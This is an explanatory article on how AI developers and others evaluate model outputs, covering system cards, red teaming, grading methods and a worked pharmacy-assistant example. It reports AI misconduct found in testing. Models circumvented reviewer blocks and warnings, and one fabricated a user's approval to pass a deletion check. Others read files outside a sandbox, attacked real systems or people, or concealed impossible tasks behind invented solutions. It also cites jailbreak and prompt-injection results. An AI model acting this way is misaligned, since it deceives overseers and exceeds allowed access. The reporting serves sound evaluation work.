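# Systematic evaluation of AI model outputs, and whether AI developers give it enough resources

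## What is being evaluated, and who does the evaluating?

An evaluation of an AI model is a planned test of its outputs or behaviour, run to support a stated claim or decision. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and then produce text, computer code or actions in response to instructions. Developers do not write this behaviour line by line, so they cannot check it by reading the code. To find out whether a model gets facts right, drafts a usable contract or helps a user build a weapon, a developer has to give it the task and examine the output. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, run many such tests before they release a model and cite the results to defend the release. Whether developers put enough people, money and time into evaluation is disputed, and the answer depends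 a good deal on the kind of testing.

### Accuracy, quality and safety

An output is accurate if what it asserts is true. Its quality is how well it serves the person who asked, which depends on whether it covers what matters, reads clearly and is no longer than it needs to be. Its safety depends on whether it causes harm or helps someone else cause it.

Suppose a person asks a chatbot which household cleaning products they should never mix. The chatbot might reply that they should never mix products whose ingredients react dangerously with each other, which is true but unhelpful. It might write two friendly, well-organised paragraphs warning that baking soda and washing-up liquid give off poisonous gas. This is false, though believing it would harm nobody. Or it might list the right products and explain, correctly, how much of each would fill a small room with a lethal gas. A test of accuracy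 alone would fail only the second answer, a test of safety alone would fail only the third, and both would pass the first.

Developers have to turn these ideas into something they can count. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a convenient example because its system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards) covers all of them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI tested accuracy using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one.

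OpenAI measured the quality of medical answers with HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with a list of what a good reply should cover. Long replies gain points just by mentioning more, so OpenAI subtracts points from replies over 2,000 characters and adds some to shorter ones. This correction can reverse a ranking. The older GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the correction but trails by 56.5 to 58.3 afterward.

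For safety, OpenAI reports the share of replies and actions that do not break its own policies. A tester with different rules would get a different number from the same replies. OpenAI also checks for needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold

*Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed standard form for documenting evaluations, distinguishes general properties, such as accuracy, from capabilities, the particular things a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". But evaluators observe only performance and have to infer capability from it. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, because it refused, or because it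 had a poor scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task.

Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test, but OpenAI still treats its capability results as a lower bound. Refusals alone can change a score noticeably. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Anthropic addresses this by running some tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, sold with two levels of safeguards).

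What a model tends to do is a separate question from what it can do, because it may be able to do many things that it rarely or never does unprompted. Evaluators also separately test safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusal training, filters or restricted access. They test these by attacking them, usually through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave.

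OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a result of each kind for hacking. On capability, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) in which the model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on them, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

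To test tendency, OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking problems, planted decoy targets in the surrounding systems, and checked whether the model would attack the decoys instead of the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. To test safeguards, OpenAI tried a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, and Sol refused 59%.

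Astra could break into well-defended systems, but in these tests it left the decoys alone. OpenAI warns that the decoy result comes from two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and gives limited evidence about other tasks. The refusal rate describes only the model's own behaviour, and the finished product also has separate filters.

All of these tests measure the model's outputs. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, contrasts them with tests of what happens when people use the model. One such test is an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. A model may recite a laboratory protocol perfectly without helping a would-be attacker make progress. CSET cites an uplift study on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise affected their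 success more than access to a model did.

### One model, from checkpoint to monitoring

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then reward good behaviour in further training. They save versions, called checkpoints, along the way. Anthropic, which calls them snapshots, tests several during training and judges a model's risk from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

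OpenAI agents other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to harden its own systems. Soon afterwards, it judged that Astra might reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. "Critical" is one of OpenAI's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back.

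OpenAI then encrypted Astra's checkpoints and set up alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends and could block it from internal use. Astra became widely available to staff as a coding agent only after a period of restricted internal use. Monitors covered all its work with tools and could page a human to stop it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so tests just before launch come too late for them.

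The main set of tests still comes before release. OpenAI wrote some of Astra's tests after training had finished, so the model could not have practised on them. In one, an automatic reviewer blocks an action. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model meets a warning or a denied request in workplace software. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as it had with Sol.

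Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems, also tested Astra. It tried 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads while working. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol.

The next step is the release decision: whether to launch a model, launch it with limits, delay it or cancel it. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards, and launched on September 3 with advanced cybersecurity work open only to a small group of testers.

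Evaluation continues after that. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop the work. OpenAI found that it had misconfigured its HealthBench runs, and corrected the published scores on September 22. Errors that users flag in one model become test material for the next, and the accuracy test described above came from such errors.

### Who tests, and what they can see

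Product-quality teams inside a developer assess whether people will find the model useful, and they can draw on real conversations that no outsider could collect. Early customers also test models. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, tried Astra on complex legal tasks, and its head of applied research praises the model in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Such tests show a customer how well the model does that customer's work and little else, and the seller chooses which customers to quote.

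Dangerous-capability teams test whether models help with weapons, hacking and similar harms, and they often work alongside colleagues who study alignment. These evaluators have the most access to a model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's researchers had the checkpoints, the helpful-only version, training records, the model's internal activity and logs of its use by staff. In the logs, they found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they monitored. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model passed it by quoting approval that the user had never written.

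Developers also pay outsiders to help evaluate their models. Anthropic recruits crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, run safety checks and attack the model. It also brings in specialists to assess weapons risks. For Mythos 5.1, they generally worked with a helpful-only checkpoint and scored how much help it gave on a scale from 0 to 4. Their judgements depend on the sessions they see, which vary. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0. Experts can also estimate how long work would take without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's next system card, quotes graders who estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

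Independent evaluators may be businesses like Gray Swan or non-profits like METR, which studies how far AI systems can act on their own. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR based its assessment mainly on this information from Anthropic and ran a few tests of its own to complement it.

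In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort external evaluators' access into three levels. With "black-box" access, the lowest level, the evaluator sends prompts, reads replies and learns little else. With "white-box" access, the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's inner workings and receives comprehensive information. "Grey-box" access lies between them.

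A tester with no arrangement at all may not know which model is answering. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's filters intercepted certain prompts, and that in Anthropic's apps a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Some evaluators used a coding tool that recorded the switch only in a separate log, so those who did not search the logs were partly grading the wrong model.

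Outsiders have found problems despite their narrower view. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal alignment tests, caught several recent incidents. In one, Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. AISI was set up in November 2023, and ten other countries have similar bodies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Politics can also limit its access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI unreleased models, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested Astra before its release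 and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but it had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps.

The field has been moving toward those longer tests. CSET likens a benchmark to a school exam, and the older tests do resemble one, with short questions that each have a known answer. WMDP, a multiple-choice set on dangerous knowledge, is one of these and is still used. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as open questions, to make them harder and more realistic. In OSWorld 2.0 the model has to operate a computer, and Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By November 2026 a single task could take more than a day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model took 30 hours in prerelease testing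 to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Agents that work for hours with real tools can also do real damage. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test, to mirror what an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming most of its work around the start of October, it tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring of every run, and reviewed how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

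## What does a systematic programme do that ad hoc testing does not?

A pharmacy chain might build a phone app assistant to answer customers' questions about doses of non-prescription medicines. The builders type in a dozen questions, such as how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the answers look right. This is ad hoc testing, in which the people who made a product try a few prompts and judge the replies by impression. It takes an afternoon and catches obvious faults. But the builders chose the questions and know how to phrase them, and a dozen is very few. An assistant that gave dangerous advice in one answer out of 50 would still have about a 78% chance of answering 12 questions safely.

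### How product teams test

Practitioners call this a "vibe check". For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on other companies' models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Twelve start with a vibe check, and only three could explain at all clearly what their vibe checks consist of. Seventeen also collect feedback from users, and 15 consult subject experts. But 17 of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. A poor answer may come from the model, its instructions or the search that supplies it with documents, and a low score does not show which to change.

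Larger samples show similar habits. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 teams in depth and surveyed people who build AI agents; 86 of the surveyed systems were in use or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the outputs, though this does not imply carelessness, since human checking can be rigorous. An earlier study at Microsoft, by Nahar and colleagues, drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to a summary by van der Maden and colleagues, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc.

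Most of these people adapt models that others trained, and the researchers found many of them through professional networks. The studies therefore reveal little about how OpenAI or Anthropic tests a new model. Still, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar start for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The team first relied on feedback from employees and users, then added tests later, beginning with narrow matters such as concision.

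### The decision, the claim and the definition

Official guidance on better evaluation is recent. In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) came next, from NAAIMES, a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose any tests. In August NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a four-stage method for organisations that need to design their own tests.

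The pharmacy chain has to decide whether to open its assistant to all customers. To justify doing so, it wants to claim that fewer than one in 200 answers to the questions customers normally ask would, if followed, lead to an unsafe dose. The chief pharmacist sets this limit before anyone sees a result. The company also writes down that the assistant will stay with a small pilot group unless the whole margin of error falls below the limit.

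Next the company must define an unsafe answer. A wrong number of milligrams clearly counts, as does the right number for the wrong strength of syrup, or a failure to warn about a cold remedy that contains the same ingredient. Other cases are debatable. The assistant may assume an average weight when a parent leaves out the child's, recommend a dose too small to work, or send the customer to a pharmacist when a simple number would have been enough. The company decides that guessing a child's weight is unsafe and that an ineffective dose is a different kind of error. It counts needless referrals separately, for the same reason that OpenAI checks for needless refusals. NAAIMES likewise recommends measuring the parts of a concept separately and stating what the definition leaves out, which here includes all prescription medicines.

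### Why teams skip the definition

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, a study from Microsoft Research and Cornell University, that evaluations of generative AI omit systematization, the step of spelling out the concept to be measured, more often than any other. People often understand a concept well enough to use it but not well enough to define it. Their definition can be too loose to settle what the concept covers, or so tight that it excludes cases that belong. Good practice means reading the literature and consulting experts and the people affected, which is expensive. Skipping the step causes no visible problem, because a team can still produce a score when each grader applies their own idea of "unsafe".

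Colleagues also want different things from a definition. Van der Maden et al. interviewed 19 practitioners, 13 of whom struggled to establish what to measure or what counted as good. One team settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer matches the documents supplied, because people rejected it least. This measure would miss a serious fault in the dose assistant, since an answer can match the adult leaflet word for word and be wrong for a child.

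Available data can shape the definition too. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists who build predictive models in education and healthcare. They found that these data scientists usually start from the data they have, rather than collecting data to fit a concept. They then adjust the target until it seems good enough, weighing validity against simplicity, cost and how well a model can predict it. For example, a team that wants to predict patients' need for care might predict their medical bills instead. Guerdan and colleagues warn that much advice on measuring AI assumes resources that such teams lack.

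Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could make the work cheaper. They used OpenAI's o3 model to define two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, in two ways. One method used a single detailed prompt. The other used a group of AI agents that reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts, and then drafted and criticised a definition. Each definition consisted of sentence patterns with blanks, such as "text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hateful expression] toward it", and a list of what could fill each blank. For comparison, they put a published paper's account of each concept into the same format. Two experts took one concept each, spent about 15 hours on it, and gave scores from 1 to 5.

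| | Hate: single prompt | Hate: AI agents | Hate: published paper | Empathy: single prompt | Empathy: AI agents | Empathy: published paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Usable for measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The AI definitions scored at least as well as the published ones, except that the agents' definition of empathy scored lower for clarity. The published definitions were not written for this format, however, so their low scores do not mean that the model understands hatred better than scholars do. The agents' main advantage over the single prompt was a record of their reasoning that an expert could inspect. Their main weakness was inconsistency. For example, they defined a target group by a list of characteristics, then left some of those characteristics out of the categories a grader would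 use.

The researchers also labelled the same texts under each definition and measured how well one set of labels predicted another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing from overall frequencies. For empathy, the results ranged from 0.12 to 0.32, so two teams that both report a score for "empathy" could be counting largely different things.

This early trial covered only two concepts, and its two experts were also co-authors. Agarwal and colleagues did not check whether the definitions led to better grading or whether practitioners would find the work easier. They recommend AI drafts as a starting point for human judgement, and a pharmacist could use one that way.

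### From real questions to a verdict

The pharmacy chain now draws 1,200 test questions at random from those customers recently put to its phone line and pilot app, after removing names. Some have spelling mistakes, leave out ages or raise three problems at once, which none of the builders' own dozen questions did. A random draw lets the company estimate how often the assistant errs in ordinary use, but it will include few rare and dangerous situations. Pharmacists therefore also write 100 hard questions, which the company scores separately so that they do not distort the estimate.

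Some of the hard questions have no safe answer without more information. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 professional tasks, shows why such questions are worth including. When a purchasing problem had no solution that met every requirement, the agents in most of their responses made up a "best effort" solution without admitting that the problem was impossible.

Next, the company decides how it will elicit the assistant's answers. Its claim is about what customers will see, so it tests the finished assistant, with the same model version, instructions, leaflet search and filters. For a claim about misuse, such as whether someone could extract a lethal dose, testers would need to push the assistant much harder for harmful answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that signatories to the European Union's code of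 practice for general-purpose AI must match elicitation to the expected use and to the abilities of likely misusers.

The team can still improve its instructions, but only with questions that are not in the final test. NAAIMES calls tuning on the final test set one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test, though a team with plenty of questions can tune on a smaller share. It also advises small trial runs first, which might reveal, for instance, that the answer key relies on an outdated leaflet.

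Two pharmacists independently mark 200 answers against the definition, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definition where it is unclear. Anthropic similarly considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A model judge, an AI model that grades another model's outputs, then screens the remaining answers. Pharmacists check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

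They find three unsafe answers in 1,200, or 0.25%, which is half the limit. But another 1,200 questions would have given a somewhat different count. The 95% confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, runs from about 0.05% to 0.73%. Because the upper end is above the 0.5% limit, the assistant stays in the pilot. If the company had not written its rule in advance, a team eager to launch could have called 0.25% a pass. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had asked whether a product would be withdrawn if it scored badly, and nobody would answer. NAAIMES goes further and recommends approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting work with the model.

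The company has kept full logs, so it can find the cause. In all three cases the customer had named two products, and the assistant had looked up only one leaflet. The team changes the search and draws 1,200 fresh questions, because the old ones would now make the assistant look safer than it is. This time there is one unsafe answer, and the upper end of the interval for the rate of unsafe answers is about 0.46%.

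The rule is stricter for the hard questions: the assistant must get each one right five times in a row, because a model's answers vary. This is demanding, since an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three consecutive trials only 42% of the time, by Anthropic's calculation. The assistant passes, and the company launches it.

### What others need in order to check it

A regulator or a rival can judge this result only if the report contains enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. They wrote it for benchmarks of chemical and biological danger, but most of it also applies to tests on medicine doses.

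| What STREAM asks for | What the pharmacy chain would report |
|---|---|
| The risk, the results that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample item | Unsafe doses, the 0.5% limit, and one question with its answer |
| The number and type of items, and how graders worked and agreed | 1,200 random and 100 hard questions, the grading guide, and agreement between pharmacists and with the model judge |
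| The exact model version, active safeguards and elicitation methods | The version, instructions, leaflet search and filters |
| Typical scores, uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions | Both rounds of testing, including the failed one, with their intervals |
| A human baseline, or a reason for its absence and another comparison | Pharmacists' own error rate on some of the same questions |
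| Conclusions, what would overturn them, forecasts, disagreements, and the time allowed to interpret results before launch | The launch decision, any pharmacist's dissent, and the days between the last result and the launch |

Studies of health chatbots have their own reporting standard, CHART. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* says that CHART stresses archiving the responses and reporting potentially harmful ones. The study put 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children to five chatbots, and it notes that a chatbot may keep its name while the model behind it changes. Without the exact version, readers can't tell which model the pharmacists graded.

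If some details would help people do harm, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. They also stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation itself, so a full and honest account of a weak test could still score well.

### Keeping the failures and watching for new ones

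The company turns each of the three unsafe answers, with several variations, into a regression test, which checks that a fault has not returned. It runs these tests whenever the model, the instructions or a leaflet changes. Anthropic expects such a set to pass nearly 100% of the time, so any drop points to something broken. It also advises testing cases where a behaviour should not occur. Otherwise the team might fix the assistant's failure to mention shared ingredients by making it warn every customer about them, including those who take only one medicine.

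After launch, pharmacists review a random sample of conversations each week. Complaints alone are not enough, because a customer who takes too much medicine may never connect it with the app. Pan and colleagues report a similar problem with an AI insurance agent, whose errors were discovered only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. They also saw teams in several industries start with a small set of trusted questions and answers, then expand it from real use with experts' help. The pharmacy likewise turns new failures into regression tests.

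### Who does the work

The pharmacist defines an unsafe answer and settles disputed grades. A measurement specialist uses that definition to write a sampling plan and a grading guide, and calculates an uncertainty interval for the result. A test engineer builds the software that runs the questions and keeps track of versions and logs. A red teamer tries to get the model to state a lethal dose, perhaps by claiming to be a nurse. Someone must also be responsible for the result, and that person should not report to the team whose launch depends on it.

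These people can be hard to get. Participants in the study by van der Maden and colleagues said that specialist experts were expensive to recruit and that colleagues found grading boring. Ten of the 19 had to campaign inside their organisations to get resources or attention for evaluation. One said that when findings arrive late, the team launches anyway, promises to deal with the problem afterwards, and never invests in a fix. In a small company one person may fill two of these roles, but an owner who can delay a launch needs the backing of senior management.

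### When the process becomes paperwork

A company can complete an evaluation checklist without letting the results change its launch date. One interviewee described collecting groundedness scores with no plan for using them, and thought the team might ignore scores it disliked. Filling in forms also takes time away from the informal testing that turns up surprises. Another team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The builders had not noticed this and probably would not have written a test for it. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such informal "vibe checks" are a sensible adaptation to products whose answers vary and whose users disagree about what is good.

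A formal process is best built from the informal one and sized to the possible harm. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. One of the 19 interviewees, who works on a creative-writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and recorded scores in a spreadsheet. The scores were still based on impressions, but they made it possible to compare prompts. That may be enough for fiction, where a bad answer wastes a few minutes of a writer's time.

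Anthropic adds that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks. Anthropic sells models, so it benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but the saving is plausible because a team can rerun its old tests on a new model. To keep paperwork down, a company can drop any test whose result would not change its plans. The pharmacy chain wrote down which result would change its plans before it began testing.

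## How are outputs graded for accuracy, quality and safety?

Pharmacists graded the dose assistant by reading its answers, and a model judge screened most of them. Many evaluations don't need a reader. If a question has one short correct answer, a program can compare the model's reply with an answer key and mark thousands of replies in seconds. Grading becomes harder as the number of acceptable answers grows. Grading is hardest for some safety questions, because the evaluator wants to know what a person or an agent will go on to do, which no answer key covers.

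### Checking answers, code and claims

Exact matching works well for multiple-choice questions, where a program only compares letters. It works less well for free-form answers, because a strict program marks "24.80" wrong if the key has "24.8". Evaluators therefore often use a language model to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the key. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that four used language models for some of the grading. They warn that such a grader may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer.

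Code can be graded by running it. In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model writes a fix for a software project, and the fix passes if the project's tests pass. This method accepts any working fix, even one very different from the original programmer's, but it also accepts a faulty fix if the tests don't catch the fault.

Two categories, such as correct and incorrect, are often too few. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions with four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and the question counts as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know. The grader is also a model, which the researchers chose because it agreed with human graders better than the other models they tried.

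A grader can split a longer reply into claims and check each one against a trusted source. Suppose the dose assistant tells an adult to take one or two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, to wait at least four hours between doses, and to take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, then says they can also take a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. Three of the four claims are right, so the reply scores 75%, but the fourth could put the customer in hospital. Evaluators can weight claims by seriousness, or fail any reply that contains a falsehood. They also need to measure what the reply left out, because a reply with only one correct claim would score 100%.

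### Scoring that does not reward guessing

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

Evaluators can instead penalise errors. They pick a confidence threshold, t, and give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t). Multiplying this by 1−t gives p − t, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when p is greater than t.

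With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain and score 0.

Deducting three points for each wrong answer can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The first guesses on the other 40 and, on average, gets 70 right and 30 wrong overall. The second abstains on those 40. The first model has higher accuracy, 70% to 60%, but with the deduction it scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the second scores 60.

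Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, build a broader argument on this, starting with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

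Later training can reduce these hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. The paper argues that they persist because developers choose models and training methods by benchmark scores. Nine of the ten benchmarks that the researchers reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that gives that answer whenever it is unsure will score lower on them than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Another specialised hallucination test would not change this, so the researchers want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question.

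In the later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by giving four models 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple remedy for hallucination. With the remedy, the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores before and after the remedy; the penalised scores subtract one point for each error.

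| | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalised score, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalised score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

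A developer looking only at the first column would reject the remedy, although it cut errors in every model. With the rule stated, the remedy helped on both measures. Part of that improvement is by design, because the remedy picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining when the question carried no penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty rose to 3 or 9 points, so a model that abstained from every question would have beaten them.

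The experiment confirms that the incentive exists but does not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers following it. The researchers concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. The three outcomes also leave no room for a hedged answer such as "I would guess Tuesday".

Jackson and colleagues' benchmark already works this way. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. When it launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 got about half of the questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 got 36% right and about 31% wrong, and had the highest net score, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

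Scores have since risen a great deal. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and it is a poor measure of knowledge on its own. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

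### Ratings, preferences and rubrics

Graders rarely have an answer key for quality, so the simplest method is to ask people to rate each reply, say from 1 to 5. But a strict rater may give a 3 to a reply that a generous rater would give a 4. Pairwise preference avoids this problem by having raters choose the better of two replies to the same request. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. A model can have a high win rate without giving good replies, because the replies it beat may have been terrible.

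Expert rubrics give an absolute score. Specialists list what a good reply should contain and how many points each item is worth, as doctors might for a question about chest pain. Graders then make several narrow judgements instead of one broad one. The list can still miss something. It can also reward padding, so OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

A model judge can apply any of these methods at scale, but it has its own biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, on pairs of replies that deserved a tie. In some pairs the content was identical, but one reply had headings and bullet points and the other was plain prose. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the formatted reply minus the share for plain prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68, and GPT-4o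 did best with 0.10. The formatting might have made the replies easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted reply 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

As judges, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models favoured padded replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured concise ones. The order of the replies hardly mattered, although it was a well-known problem in earlier judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 kinds of bias, including those related to authority, race and gender, and finds that even strong judges remain highly susceptible to several of them.

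Better instructions help AI judges match human preferences. Soumik had each judge score the replies on a rubric, reason step by step, and repeat the comparison with the order reversed, recording a tie if the two verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. The highest agreement, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, was still only 71%.

### How well judges agree with people

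The percentage of replies on which two graders agree can be misleading, because some of that agreement may be chance. If each grader passes 90% of replies at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two graders who each pass 90% of replies agreed 91% of the time, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

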